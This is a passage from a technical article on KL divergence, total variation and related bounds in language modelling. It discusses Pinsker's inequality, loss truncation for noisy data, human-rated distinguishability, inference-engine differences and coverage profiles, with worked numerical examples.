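By Jensen's inequality, the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio under P, and that average is 1 + Σ(P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). Each absolute difference |P(x) − Q(x)| is at most TV, and together they sum to 2 TV, so Σ(P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) is at most 2 TV²/q_min.

Since log(1 + t) is at most t, this bound and Pinsker's inequality together put the KL divergence between 2 TV² and 2 TV²/q_min. These limits differ by a factor of two when the model is a fair coin, but by much more for text. The Qwen models' vocabulary has 151,643 tokens, so some token has a probability of at most 1/151,643. Even for a single token and a total variation of 0.01, the original bound, with the logarithm, is then at least 3.4 nats.

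Berend and colleagues originally used the name "reverse Pinsker inequality" for a different result, about the lowest divergence possible at a given distance from a fixed Q. That result doesn't put an upper limit on the divergence of any particular pair.

### The best model depends on the measure

If one of the candidate models equals the data distribution, its KL divergence and total variation are both zero, so both measures favor it. Under misspecification, no candidate equals the data distribution, and the two measures can favor very different models.

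Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data that form two groups, the larger representing valid data and the smaller representing noise. For example, suppose 80% of the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and 20% follow one with mean 10, both with standard deviation 1. The single bell curve with the lowest log loss has the same mean and variance as all the data combined.

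| Model | KL | TV |
|---|---|---|
| lowest log loss: mean 2, standard deviation 4.12 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| fits the larger group only: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 9.50 | 0.20 |

The first model stretches across both groups because log loss heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to a fifth of the data, so 29% of its samples fall between 3 and 7, where there are almost no data. The second model gives almost no probability to the smaller group, so its log loss is high, but its samples all resemble the data. No bell curve has a noticeably lower total variation than the second model, but any standard deviation from 1 to 1.25 gives practically the same value, so minimizing total variation doesn't even recover the width of the larger group.

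If the smaller group moves from 10 to 100, the model with the lowest log loss moves to a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40. The model with the lowest total variation doesn't change, because missing a group adds at most that group's share of the data to the total variation.

This gives a guarantee when a fraction ε of the training data is noise. The total variation between the noisy and clean data is then at most ε, so measuring a model against one instead of the other changes its total variation by at most ε. The model with the smallest total variation from the noisy data is therefore within 2ε of the best achievable on the clean data. In the example, ε is 0.2 and a perfect model of the clean data is available, so the model chosen this way has a total variation of at most 0.4 from the clean data, compared with 0.63 for the model with the lowest log loss.

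This all depends on the model being too simple to represent two groups. A model that could represent them would reach zero on both measures by reproducing the noise too. Total variation also doesn't distinguish noise from valid data. A simple model fit by minimizing it would still neglect the smaller group if that group were valid and the larger one were wrong.

### Headlines that add facts

Kang and Hashimoto argued that real datasets resemble the two-group example. They sorted by hand 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news articles and headlines used to train summarization models, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article text given to the model. One headline said that Microsoft would release its software on Thursday, but the text gave no day. A model that gives such headlines a high probability has to produce days without support from the text, and they will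 often be wrong.

Headlines that added new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 added facts. This suggested a simple way to find bad examples without reading them, by looking for those with the highest loss.

Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data with ordinary log loss. At the start of training, losses say little about which examples are bad. The bad examples also still teach the model to write fluently.
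2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that a fraction c of examples exceed. The program collects the losses of the last 10,000 examples and updates this threshold every 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above the threshold to zero, so that it has no effect on the model.

For the headlines, half of the 200,000 training updates came before truncation began and half came after. The set of dropped examples changes as the model changes.

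In the two-group example, the model from the first step has a mean of 2, so the group at 10 has the highest losses. Dropping 20% of the data (c = 0.2) removes almost exactly that group, and continued training moves the model to the larger group. But c has to be about right. With c = 0.6, the procedure also discards the outer half of the larger group, and the model ends up with a standard deviation of 0.38. The total variation is then 0.53, hardly better than without truncation.

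### The bound behind truncation

Let T be the distribution of the examples that remain after dropping a fraction c of the data. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

TV(P,Q)² ≤ KL(T‖Q)/2 + 2c + c²

The KL divergence now covers only the remaining examples, so it can be small even when KL(P‖Q) is infinite. If Q fits those examples perfectly and never produces the dropped ones, its total variation from the full data is c, the fraction dropped, and the bound is √(2c + c²). At c = 0.1, the total variation is 0.1 and the bound is 0.46.

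Their proof contains a better bound. Dropping a fraction c of the data moves the distribution by a total variation of at most c. By the triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality,

TV(P,Q) ≤ c + TV(T,Q) ≤ c + √(KL(T‖Q)/2)

This bound is exact when Q fits the remaining data perfectly and never produces the removed data. The published version squares the bound and then replaces TV(T,Q) with 1 in the cross term 2c TV(T,Q), which loses most of the benefit when the model fits well.

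Counting the overlap of the distributions improves the bound a little more. P gives each outcome at least 1 − c times the probability that T does, so P and Q overlap by at least 1 − c times as much as T and Q do. It follows that

TV(P,Q) ≤ c + (1 − c)√(KL(T‖Q)/2)

The next table compares the three for a KL divergence of 0.02 from the remaining data.

| Fraction dropped | Published bound | Triangle inequality | Overlap |
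|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | vacuous | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The published bound is vacuous whenever c is above 0.414, however well the model fits. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 for the headlines, which makes the bound at least 1.25. They define c as the fraction dropped, but they also report good results at c = 0.9, which would leave a tenth of the data. Their figures may therefore be the fraction kept. In that case, c would be 0.4 for the headlines, and the bound would still be at least 0.98.

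A developer couldn't compute any of these bounds without knowing the entropy of the remaining data. Using the log loss in place of the KL divergence doesn't help, because even the headlines without new facts had an average loss of 20.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality is vacuous at 2 nats or more.

All three bounds also apply to the distance from the full data, including the noise, so none can be lower than c. If truncation removes exactly the bad examples, the developer cares about TV(T,Q), which the ordinary Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(KL(T‖Q)/2) with no penalty for the dropped data.

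### Measuring distinguishability with human ratings

Kang and Hashimoto tested whether truncation made headlines harder to distinguish from human-written ones. They used HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), a score that Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) introduced in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*.

The best test for telling P from Q needs only two numbers for each text, P(x) and Q(x). The model supplies Q(x). In place of P(x), Hashimoto and colleagues use crowd workers' average rating of how typical the text is. On short Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the comment's frequency. A simple classifier then labels each text as coming from P or Q, based on the 16 texts with the most similar pairs of numbers. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate.

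The best test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, so a perfect classifier would give a HUSE of 1 − TV. A score of 1 means nobody can tell the model's texts from human ones, and 0 means the classifier always can. Because ratings are an imperfect substitute for P(x), the measured score tends to be too high. A low HUSE therefore shows that a model is far from the data, but a model with a high HUSE may be far from it too.

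The score has two parts. HUSE-Q, for quality, is twice the error rate of a classifier that sees only the human ratings. HUSE-D, for diversity, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, and it falls when knowing the model's probabilities helps the classifier tell the model's texts from human ones. For example, a model that writes the same excellent headline for every flood has high quality and low diversity.

| Method | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
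|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Loss truncation, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Log loss, sampling from the 100 likeliest words | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Beam search looks for the most probable headline instead of drawing one at random. Rejection sampling draws many headlines and picks one at random from the 10% with the lowest log loss.

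Truncation clearly did better than restricting the words that an ordinary model can choose, which raised quality only by giving up a lot of diversity. Its advantage over ordinary sampling from the log loss model is much less certain. The classifier was right about 71% of the time with truncation and 72.5% without it. Kang and Hashimoto give no error bars for HUSE, but they collected ratings for 312 pairs of articles and headlines. If each score comes from about 600 classified headlines, its standard error is roughly 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 difference between the two scores. The improvement in quality is large enough to be real. Kang and Hashimoto say it came without a substantial loss of diversity, but diversity fell by 0.10 while quality rose by 0.12, so the two changes nearly cancel.

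They also asked crowd workers how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article.

| Headlines | Mean factuality rating |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation, rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Written by people | 3.63 |
| Log loss, beam search | 3.51 |
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 2.96 |

The standard errors are 0.05 or 0.06, so these differences are more reliable. The human headlines scored lower than the best model's because about a third of them add facts. However, the best model combines truncation with rejection sampling. The ratings don't cover truncation alone, or rejection sampling from the log loss model, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to truncation.

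The most factual headlines were also among the easiest to distinguish from human ones. Their HUSE of 0.04 implies a total variation of at least about 0.96. Samples that nobody can tell from human text must be as good as human text, which is why Kang and Hashimoto recommend distinguishability as a goal. But when a third of the human headlines contain unsupported facts, a developer who wants accurate headlines needs a different goal.

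### Does a tight bound explain the success of log loss?

Kang and Hashimoto offer an explanation for why log loss works well for many tasks. They write that when there is little uncertainty, the KL divergence is small and Pinsker's inequality becomes tight.

Low uncertainty in the data means low entropy, but low entropy doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. A small divergence makes Pinsker's bound tight only if the model's errors are evenly spread.

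The bound is loose for tasks in which every input has one correct output, the clearest case of low uncertainty. If the model assigns probability q to the correct output, the total variation is 1 − q and the KL divergence is −log q.

| q | KL | TV | Pinsker's limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.0709 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |

At q = 0.9999, Pinsker's limit is 71 times the total variation, and it becomes looser still as the model improves.

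A different argument does explain why log loss works in this case. The entropy is zero, so the log loss equals the KL divergence, and every wrong output is one that never occurs in the data. The bound for such outputs has no square root, so the log loss is an upper bound on the total variation. When all the errors are small, the two are almost equal, so minimizing one is nearly the same as minimizing the other.

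### What truncation throws away

A high loss means that the model gave an example a low probability, but the example may still be correct. In the three-word example, dropping the tenth of the data with the highest loss would remove cocoa, although one writer in ten really does choose it. A model trained on the remaining data would never predict cocoa.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, describe this drawback in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under the data, and recall is the share of the data that the model covers. They prove that truncation amounts to maximizing precision while fixing recall at 1 − c. The truncated loss does not penalize the model for failing to cover the dropped fraction.

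Their experiment shows a milder effect. They trained Olmo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to write stories from prompts. Dropping 25% of the data raised precision from 81.4% to 85.5% and left recall at 8.9%, though recall was already so low that it had little room to fall. But MAUVE, a general measure of similarity to human text, fell from 0.104 to 0.074.

Truncation also fails to remove bad examples whose loss is low. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested truncation on five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number, date or similar item that was not in the source.

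| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical abstracts) | 69.3% | 42.7% |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% |
| XSum (BBC news) | 76.9% | 72.6% |

Truncation reduced hallucinations on every dataset, but on three of them the improvement was small. Flores and Cohan found that the losses of good and bad examples overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Most words in a bad summary are ordinary, and their losses outweigh those of the invented facts. Some errors are also easy to predict. Many Cochrane summaries end with a statement that the evidence is current to a certain date, although the abstract gives no date, and models learned to copy the phrase with wrong dates.

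They then tried ranking examples only by the loss on names, numbers and similar items. This lowered the hallucination rate to 20.6% on Cochrane and 6.9% on ASSET, but raised it on the other three datasets. On XSum, unsupported names had a lower average loss than supported ones. An earlier paper, *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021), dropped individual high-loss words instead of whole summaries, which also made the model's summaries more factual.

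High loss is a better sign of noise in some other tasks. *MANTRA* (2025) tracked the losses of models learning to describe computer code from data with known amounts of noise. After the second pass through the data, the losses formed two distinct groups, which the paper relates to clean and noisy examples.

### Filtering by loss since 2025

Developers still discard examples with a high loss. *SynthCoder* (2025), on training code-completion models, drops the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity because they contain more errors. It also drops the 5% with the lowest, on the grounds that the model already knows them. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) trains a classifier of sentence difficulty on the 75% of examples with the lowest loss in each pass. It counts an example as noise only if all five passes exclude it, which makes the result less sensitive to chance.

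*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues against using perplexity to filter the much larger datasets used to train language models from scratch, because computing it for every document is slow and a model's probabilities are least reliable on the noisy or unfamiliar text where they matter for filtering. The paper's alternative uses only how common a document's words are. It was over 1,000 times faster and had the best average score on 20 benchmarks.

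Large models may not need much filtering. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that making 5% of the training data random noise raised the log loss by only 0.2%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web pages and on five filtered versions of the same pages. Hashimoto also co-wrote the loss truncation paper, but these filters used language, repetition and other signs of quality, not loss.

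The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered pages. From 330 million parameters upward, training on the unfiltered pages gave the best results if it went on for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process good and bad data separately, whereas a small one has to compromise. The bell curve stretched across two groups is a similar compromise.

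Filtering still helps when computing power is limited. They estimate that, for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw pages would overtake training on pages selected by a standard filter only at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

They also expect false statements to remain harmful, since a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if its training data often include that claim. Bad data do little damage if the model can recognize them from the context. When Mohri and colleagues looked only at the first word of each page, the model trained on shuffled pages lost its advantage, because nothing had yet shown whether the page was shuffled. Headlines with invented facts pose the same problem at any model size. The article about Microsoft doesn't show whether the headline writer will add a day of the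 week, so a model trained on such headlines has to give some probability to an added day every time.

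## From per-token loss to whole texts

Developers usually report log loss per token, but people read whole texts. A model can predict each token almost perfectly and still write documents that are easy to tell from real ones, because small errors add up over hundreds of tokens.

### The chain rule

Let x now be a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the product of these predictions is the probability of the text:

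Q(x) = Q(x_1) × Q(x_2 | x_1) × … × Q(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

The data distribution factors in the same way. Write x_<t for the tokens before position t. Taking the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) turns the two products into a sum over positions,

log(P(x)/Q(x)) = Σ log(P(x_t | x_<t)/Q(x_t | x_<t))

and averaging both sides over real texts gives the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ E_P[KL(P(· | x_<t)‖Q(· | x_<t))]

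Each term on the right is the KL divergence of the prediction at one position, averaged over prefixes from the data. Log loss also sums over positions, so the model with the lowest loss per token has the lowest loss per text.

If the divergence averages κ nats per token, the text's divergence is nκ, and Pinsker's inequality becomes

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(nκ/2)

| Tokens | KL at 0.01 nats per token | Pinsker's limit on TV | Nats per token needed for a limit of 0.1 |
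|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.316 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | vacuous | 0.00002 |

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the inequality is vacuous for texts of 200 tokens (a long paragraph of English) or more. To keep the same guarantee for texts twice as long, a developer has to halve the divergence per token.

The prefixes in the chain rule come from real texts, but a model generating text continues its own output. An early mistake can lead it to a prefix that never occurs in the data, and log loss doesn't measure what the model does after that. The bound on total variation still holds for the texts it generates. If a text reaches such a prefix at token 50, it already counts as different from the data, and later mistakes in it can't increase the total variation.

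### Adding up total variation

Total variation has no chain rule, which Price and colleagues consider the main reason practitioners measure KL divergence instead. The total variation between texts is only guaranteed to be at most the sum of the expected total variations between next-token predictions.

To prove this bound, we write two texts side by side, one following P and the other Q, choosing each pair of next tokens jointly so that they match as often as possible. The chance that the texts first differ at position t is at most the average total variation between the two predictions there. Summing these averages over all positions therefore bounds the probability that the texts differ at all. The total variation between P and Q over whole texts is at most that probability, so the same sum bounds it too.

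This sum can be a much worse bound than Pinsker's. Suppose P is a sequence of fair coin tosses, and Q is a sequence of tosses of a coin that lands heads 52% of the time. For each toss, the total variation between P and Q is 0.02 and the KL divergence is 0.0008.

| Tosses | Sum of the total variations | Pinsker's limit | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
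| 5,000 | 100 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The sum is vacuous after 50 tosses and Pinsker's limit after about 2,500. (At 5,000 tosses, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is 0.99.)

Each head is evidence for the biased coin and each tail is evidence for the fair one, so most of the evidence cancels. The sum grows too fast because it leaves out this cancellation. After 500 tosses, the expected number of heads is 250 for the fair coin and 260 for the biased one, but either count typically varies by about 11. The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to n and the random variation in proportion to √n, so the strength of the evidence, which is the ratio of the two, grows as √n. Pinsker's limit grows at the same rate, because it is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which adds up over the tosses.

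Adding per-token total variations works better when a single token can show whether a text came from the model or the data. Suppose a model matches the data except that each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being gibberish that never occurs in real text. Over 500 tokens, the total variations add up to 0.05, while Pinsker's limit is 0.158. The actual total variation is 0.049, since any gibberish shows that the text came from the model, and its absence is only weak evidence that the text came from the data. The bound for outputs that never occur in the data, 1 − e^(−KL), is exact here.

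### A model that emits junk 99% of the time

A low loss per token is compatible with terrible samples. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains this with an argument that it credits to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a perfect model and replace 99% of its output with junk, such as random characters. If J is the distribution of the junk, the new model is

Q(x) = 0.01 P(x) + 0.99 J(x)

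The model gives every real text at least 1% of the correct probability, so log(P(x)/Q(x)) and the KL divergence are both at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. For texts of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. If the junk never occurs in the data, the total variation is 0.99, and the best tester is right 99.5% of the time.

The original example concerns images. The log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for small images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a loss of 4.61 nats hardly affects a comparison.

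The chain rule splits the 4.61 nats into a loss for each token. Suppose that the first token is enough to tell junk from real text. On a real text, the model then gives the first token 1% of the correct probability and loses 4.61 nats. That token rules out junk, so the model predicts the other 999 tokens perfectly. Averaging over all the tokens makes the loss look small, but when the model writes its own text, the first token determines whether the whole text is junk.

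A developer couldn't rule out such a model from its log loss without knowing the entropy to within 0.0046 nats per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range for the entropy of web text is 0.074 nats wide per byte. But the developer would see the problem immediately by reading a few samples.

### Tests that see only k tokens

Pinsker's inequality gives a more useful guarantee for tests that examine only part of a text. Cao and Vempala, in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider distinguishers that see the beginning of a real text, up to a random position, followed by k more tokens. These k tokens are either the real continuation or one that the model generated from the same prefix. They prove that the distinguisher's advantage is at most

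√(k × KL(P‖Q)/(2n))

For each prefix, Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage to the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions of the next k tokens. The square root is concave, so averaging the divergences over prefixes before taking the root never lowers the bound. By the chain rule, the divergence over k tokens is the sum of k per-token divergences. Each position in the text falls into at most k of the k-token windows, so the average divergence of a window is at most k × KL(P‖Q)/n.

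KL(P‖Q)/n is the divergence per token, κ, so the bound is √(kκ/2). This is the same as Pinsker's bound for a text of k tokens, and it doesn't depend on the length of the whole document. At 0.01 nats per token, no test that sees 10 tokens has an advantage above 0.224, even if the tokens come from a book. The bound rises to 0.5 for 50 tokens and to 1 for 200, where it is vacuous again.

This kind of indistinguishability is weaker than it sounds because the prefixes are real. The model that emits junk 99% of the time passes almost every such test. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a distinguisher can detect it only at the first position, where there is no prefix. At the other 999 positions, the real prefix rules out junk, and the model continues exactly as a human writer would. The distinguisher's advantage therefore averages 0.99/1,000, or about 0.001. The guarantee is useful for a model that completes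 documents people have begun, but it implies little about documents the model writes from scratch.

### From a test to a better model

A low KL divergence limits how well any k-token test can tell a model's text from its data, but a developer doesn't know the divergence. Cao and Vempala therefore ask what follows from knowing only that a trained model has the lowest loss possible for its size.

The first step is called boosting. If a distinguisher outputs 1 more often on the model's continuations than on real ones, with advantage α, boosting multiplies the model's probability of every k-token block that the distinguisher flags by e^(−α), then rescales. This is the reweighting from the second proof of Pinsker's inequality, applied one block at a time. Overlapping blocks can't all be reweighted at once, so the construction sorts the blocks by starting position into k groups of non-overlapping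 blocks and reweights the group on which the distinguisher does best. The text's KL divergence then falls by at least α²n/(4k), so the log loss falls by at least α²/(4k) per token.

For instance, a distinguisher that sees 10 tokens and has an advantage of 0.1 can lower the loss by at least 0.00025 nats per token. Multiplying by e^(−4α) instead would raise the guaranteed reduction to about 2α²/k, or 0.002 nats per token. Since no model can lower the loss by more than κ, this stronger guarantee is equivalent to the bound α ≤ √(kκ/2).

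Boosting can also rule out distinguishers without anyone having to search for them. It combines the old model and a distinguisher into a new model that is only somewhat larger. Suppose a developer has found the lowest-loss model of one size, and that allowing a slightly larger size lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k). Then no distinguisher of the permitted size can have an advantage above ε against the first model, because adding such a distinguisher would produce a slightly larger model with a loss more than ε²/(4k) lower.

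Large improvements in loss can't continue forever. If texts consist of only two symbols, a model that gives each symbol equal probability has a loss at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, per symbol above the entropy. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, each large improvement lowers the loss by at least 0.00025 nats per symbol, so at most 2,773 increases in model size can produce a large improvement. If a developer picks a starting size at random from a range of ten times as many sizes, there is at least a 90% chance that they will need to train only two models.

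The idea of turning a test into a predictor goes back to a 1982 theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. He proved that any efficient test that can tell a sequence of bits from fair coin tosses can be used to predict some bit from the bits before it with better than chance accuracy.

### What the theorem assumes and costs

The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, and to distinguishers that are themselves such networks. Copying the whole network to build each boosted model would roughly double its size at every step, so Cao and Vempala copy only its memory. For a fixed set of symbols, the size they need is then at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest distinguisher. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the documents, but halving ε multiplies it by 16.

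Running time is a much bigger problem. Choosing the next token requires calculating how likely each choice is to lead to a block that the distinguisher flags, and the construction does this by going through all possible blocks. For k = 10, there are 1,024 blocks with two symbols and about 10^52 with the Qwen models' vocabulary. Every boosting step multiplies the time again. For two symbols, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof's upper limit on the boosted model's running time is the distinguisher's running time multiplied by a number with more than 160,000 digits.

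Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. For example, a text might state a large random number and then list its prime factors. A small distinguisher can check the text by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime. But a model that has just written the number must factor it to continue, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. The problem comes from writing the text left to right, since a program that could choose the factors first would only have to multiply them to get the number.

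The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss among all networks within the limits on size, memory and time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't guarantee this, and real training data is limited. Cao and Vempala leave open how many training texts would be enough. Given the running times involved, their result supports a connection in principle between low loss and resistance to tests more than it explains why today's models write coherently.

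### Two programs running the same model

Price and colleagues' comparison of vLLM and SGLang shows how much small differences per token can matter in practice. Both programs ran Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights, and each wrote 512 stories about a robot learning to paint. The total variation between them was 0.586 at 500 tokens, so a tester who knew both programs' probabilities could tell from one story which program wrote it 79% of the time.

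The programs disagree because computers round numbers, so the result depends on the order of the calculations and on how many texts the program processes at once. When both programs allowed the same token, their log-probabilities for it differed with a standard deviation of 0.051. For differences this small, the KL divergence is about half the variance, or 0.0013 nats per token and 0.65 nats over 500 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to 0.57. Treating the sum of the differences as normally distributed gives an estimate of 0.43.

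That calculation leaves out the 29% of stories that contain a token one program had excluded from its 20 candidates. They contribute 0.29 to the total variation. The other 71% contribute the remaining 0.30, an average of 0.42 per story, which is close to the estimate of 0.43.

The excluded tokens make the KL divergence infinite, but the total variation was still measurable because the estimator uses a bounded score. For each text, half of them from each program, compute

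|P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x))

and average the results. The score is 0 when the two programs give the text the same probability, and 1 when one of them could never have written it. Since it always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies. With exact probabilities, 1,024 texts give the total variation to within about 0.04 with 95% confidence, whatever their length. Longer texts only take more time to score.

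In practice the probabilities aren't exact. The programs' built-in scoring functions calculate probabilities differently from the way they are calculated during generation, and SGLang's gave zero probability to 37% of the stories SGLang had generated. Price and colleagues therefore made each program generate every story again, forcing it to choose the recorded tokens and noting the probability it would have given them.

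The result depends heavily on how many candidate tokens the programs keep at each step.

| Candidates kept | TV at 500 tokens | Due to excluded tokens | Due to other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The total variation also depends on the prompt. It was 0.37 for a coding task, because the model's predictions are more confident for code, and the programs disagree less about tokens with predicted probability close to 1.

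To study the effect of batching, Price and colleagues rescored the same stories in batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of 512. The estimates fell from 0.586 to 0.363 and 0.423, and they conclude that batching matters about as much as the prompt. But according to an appendix, the new scores also kept 100 candidates per token rather than 20, and keeping 100 throughout lowers the estimate to 0.45 even with the original batches. Batching may therefore account for much less of the drop than it appears to. The stories also came from the original batches, so the two lower figures aren't total variations between programs that generate text in batches of 256 or 1,024.

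A total variation of 0.586 allows average quality scores to differ by up to 59 percentage points, but there is no obvious reason for rounding errors to favor good stories or bad ones. The best tester here relies on tiny probability differences across 500 tokens, which no reader could see.

### The coverage profile

KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over real texts, and an average can be large because of a few texts or because of all of them. Chen and colleagues propose looking at the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio instead. Their coverage profile is the share of real texts that the model makes at least N times too unlikely:

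Cov_N = probability under P that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N

A low value means good coverage. The following models all have a KL divergence of 10 nats on texts of 1,000 tokens, or 0.01 nats per token.

| Where the errors are | TV | Cov_N for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| small errors on every token | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| junk in all but one text in 22,000 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1% of texts, at 1 nat per token | 0.01 | 0.01 |

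The last model is almost perfect, but it can't predict one rare kind of text, such as poems in a language that barely appears in its training data. If all texts become twice as long, its KL divergence doubles to 20 nats, because every token of those poems adds to the loss. The poems are still only 1% of the texts, so its total variation and coverage profile stay at 0.01, and its coverage remains good.

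The coverage profile matters for Best-of-N, a method in which a developer generates N answers from a model and selects the best. If a good answer is less than N times as likely in the data as in the model, N samples from the model will contain it, on average, at least as often as one sample from the data. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to do nearly as well as the source of the data.

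Good coverage doesn't make samples hard to distinguish from real text. For the model that emits junk 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 100, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 100, although the total variation is 0.99. Among 300 of its samples, there is a 95% chance of at least one real text, but somebody has to pick it out. The implication does hold in the other direction. A text with a likelihood ratio of at least N contributes at least 1 − 1/N times its probability to the total variation, so

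Cov_N ≤ TV × N/(N − 1)

KL divergence limits coverage too. Write u for log(P(x)/Q(x)). The quantity u − 1 + e^(−u) is never negative, and its average under P is at most the KL divergence, because the average of e^(−u), which is Q(x)/P(x), is at most 1. Whenever the likelihood ratio is at least N, with N above e, the quantity exceeds log N − 1. It follows that

Cov_N ≤ KL(P‖Q)/(log N − 1)

This bound is weak for long texts. If the KL divergence is 10 nats, the bound guarantees a coverage profile of at most 0.1 only when N is at least about 10^44. The required N grows exponentially with the KL divergence, and so with the length of the text if the divergence per token is constant.

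### Why training can give good coverage anyway

Chen and colleagues show that the growth of KL divergence with length is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a one-parameter class of models. For any method of choosing a model from this class using m training texts of n tokens each, there is a data distribution in the class for which the KL divergence is at least n/(4m) with probability at least 1/4. With 1,000 training texts of 10,000 tokens each, this lower bound is 2.5 nats, which is large enough to make Pinsker's inequality vacuous.

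Coverage behaves much better, provided the true distribution is among the candidates. For simple language models with d adjustable parameters, maximum likelihood reduces Cov_N to about d/m, up to logarithmic factors, and text length appears only in those factors.

To see why, compare a candidate with the true distribution on the training texts. Each text to which the candidate gives at most 1/N of the true probability lowers its log-likelihood, relative to the true distribution's, by at least log N nats. The candidate can offset this only by giving other training texts more probability than the true distribution does, and it is very unlikely to gain much that way. A candidate with poor coverage therefore fits the training data worse than the true distribution does, so maximum likelihood won't select it. The argument needs only a lower bound on the loss from each badly covered text, so it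 doesn't matter whether that loss is 10 nats or 10,000, whereas the KL divergence depends on the exact amount. For a similar reason, the Hellinger guarantee for maximum likelihood doesn't depend on the length of the texts, and it also bounds total variation.

These results describe models that exactly maximize the likelihood. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each text or small group of texts, can do worse. On some prompts the adjustments grow with the length of the text, so the developer has to take small steps, which makes the model learn slowly on other prompts. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can get worse in proportion to the length, and that rescaling the adjustments to a similar size removes this dependence.

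Experiments tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt listed the connections in a graph, and the model had to write a path from one point to another. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the length of the path, but the coverage profile didn't depend on the length.

In another experiment, the training data mixed two kinds of graph, one more common than the other, and the model was too limited to learn both perfectly. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened as the model got better at the common kind of graph and worse at the rare one. When the model was allowed many attempts per problem, coverage predicted its success better than KL divergence did, and the version with the lowest divergence was not the best one to use.

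Like KL divergence, the coverage profile depends on the unknown probabilities P(x), so Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved versions of the model. For each version, the tournament counts the held-out texts to which each rival gives at least N times as much probability, then selects the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, this picked a version that solved more problems than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

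## Training on total variation directly: the case of speculative decoding

When the data come from another model rather than from people, a developer can compute total variation and train on it directly. This is the case in speculative decoding, a method of making language models generate text faster. Total variation determines how fast the method runs, so experiments can measure how much speed a developer loses by training on KL divergence instead.

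### The acceptance rule

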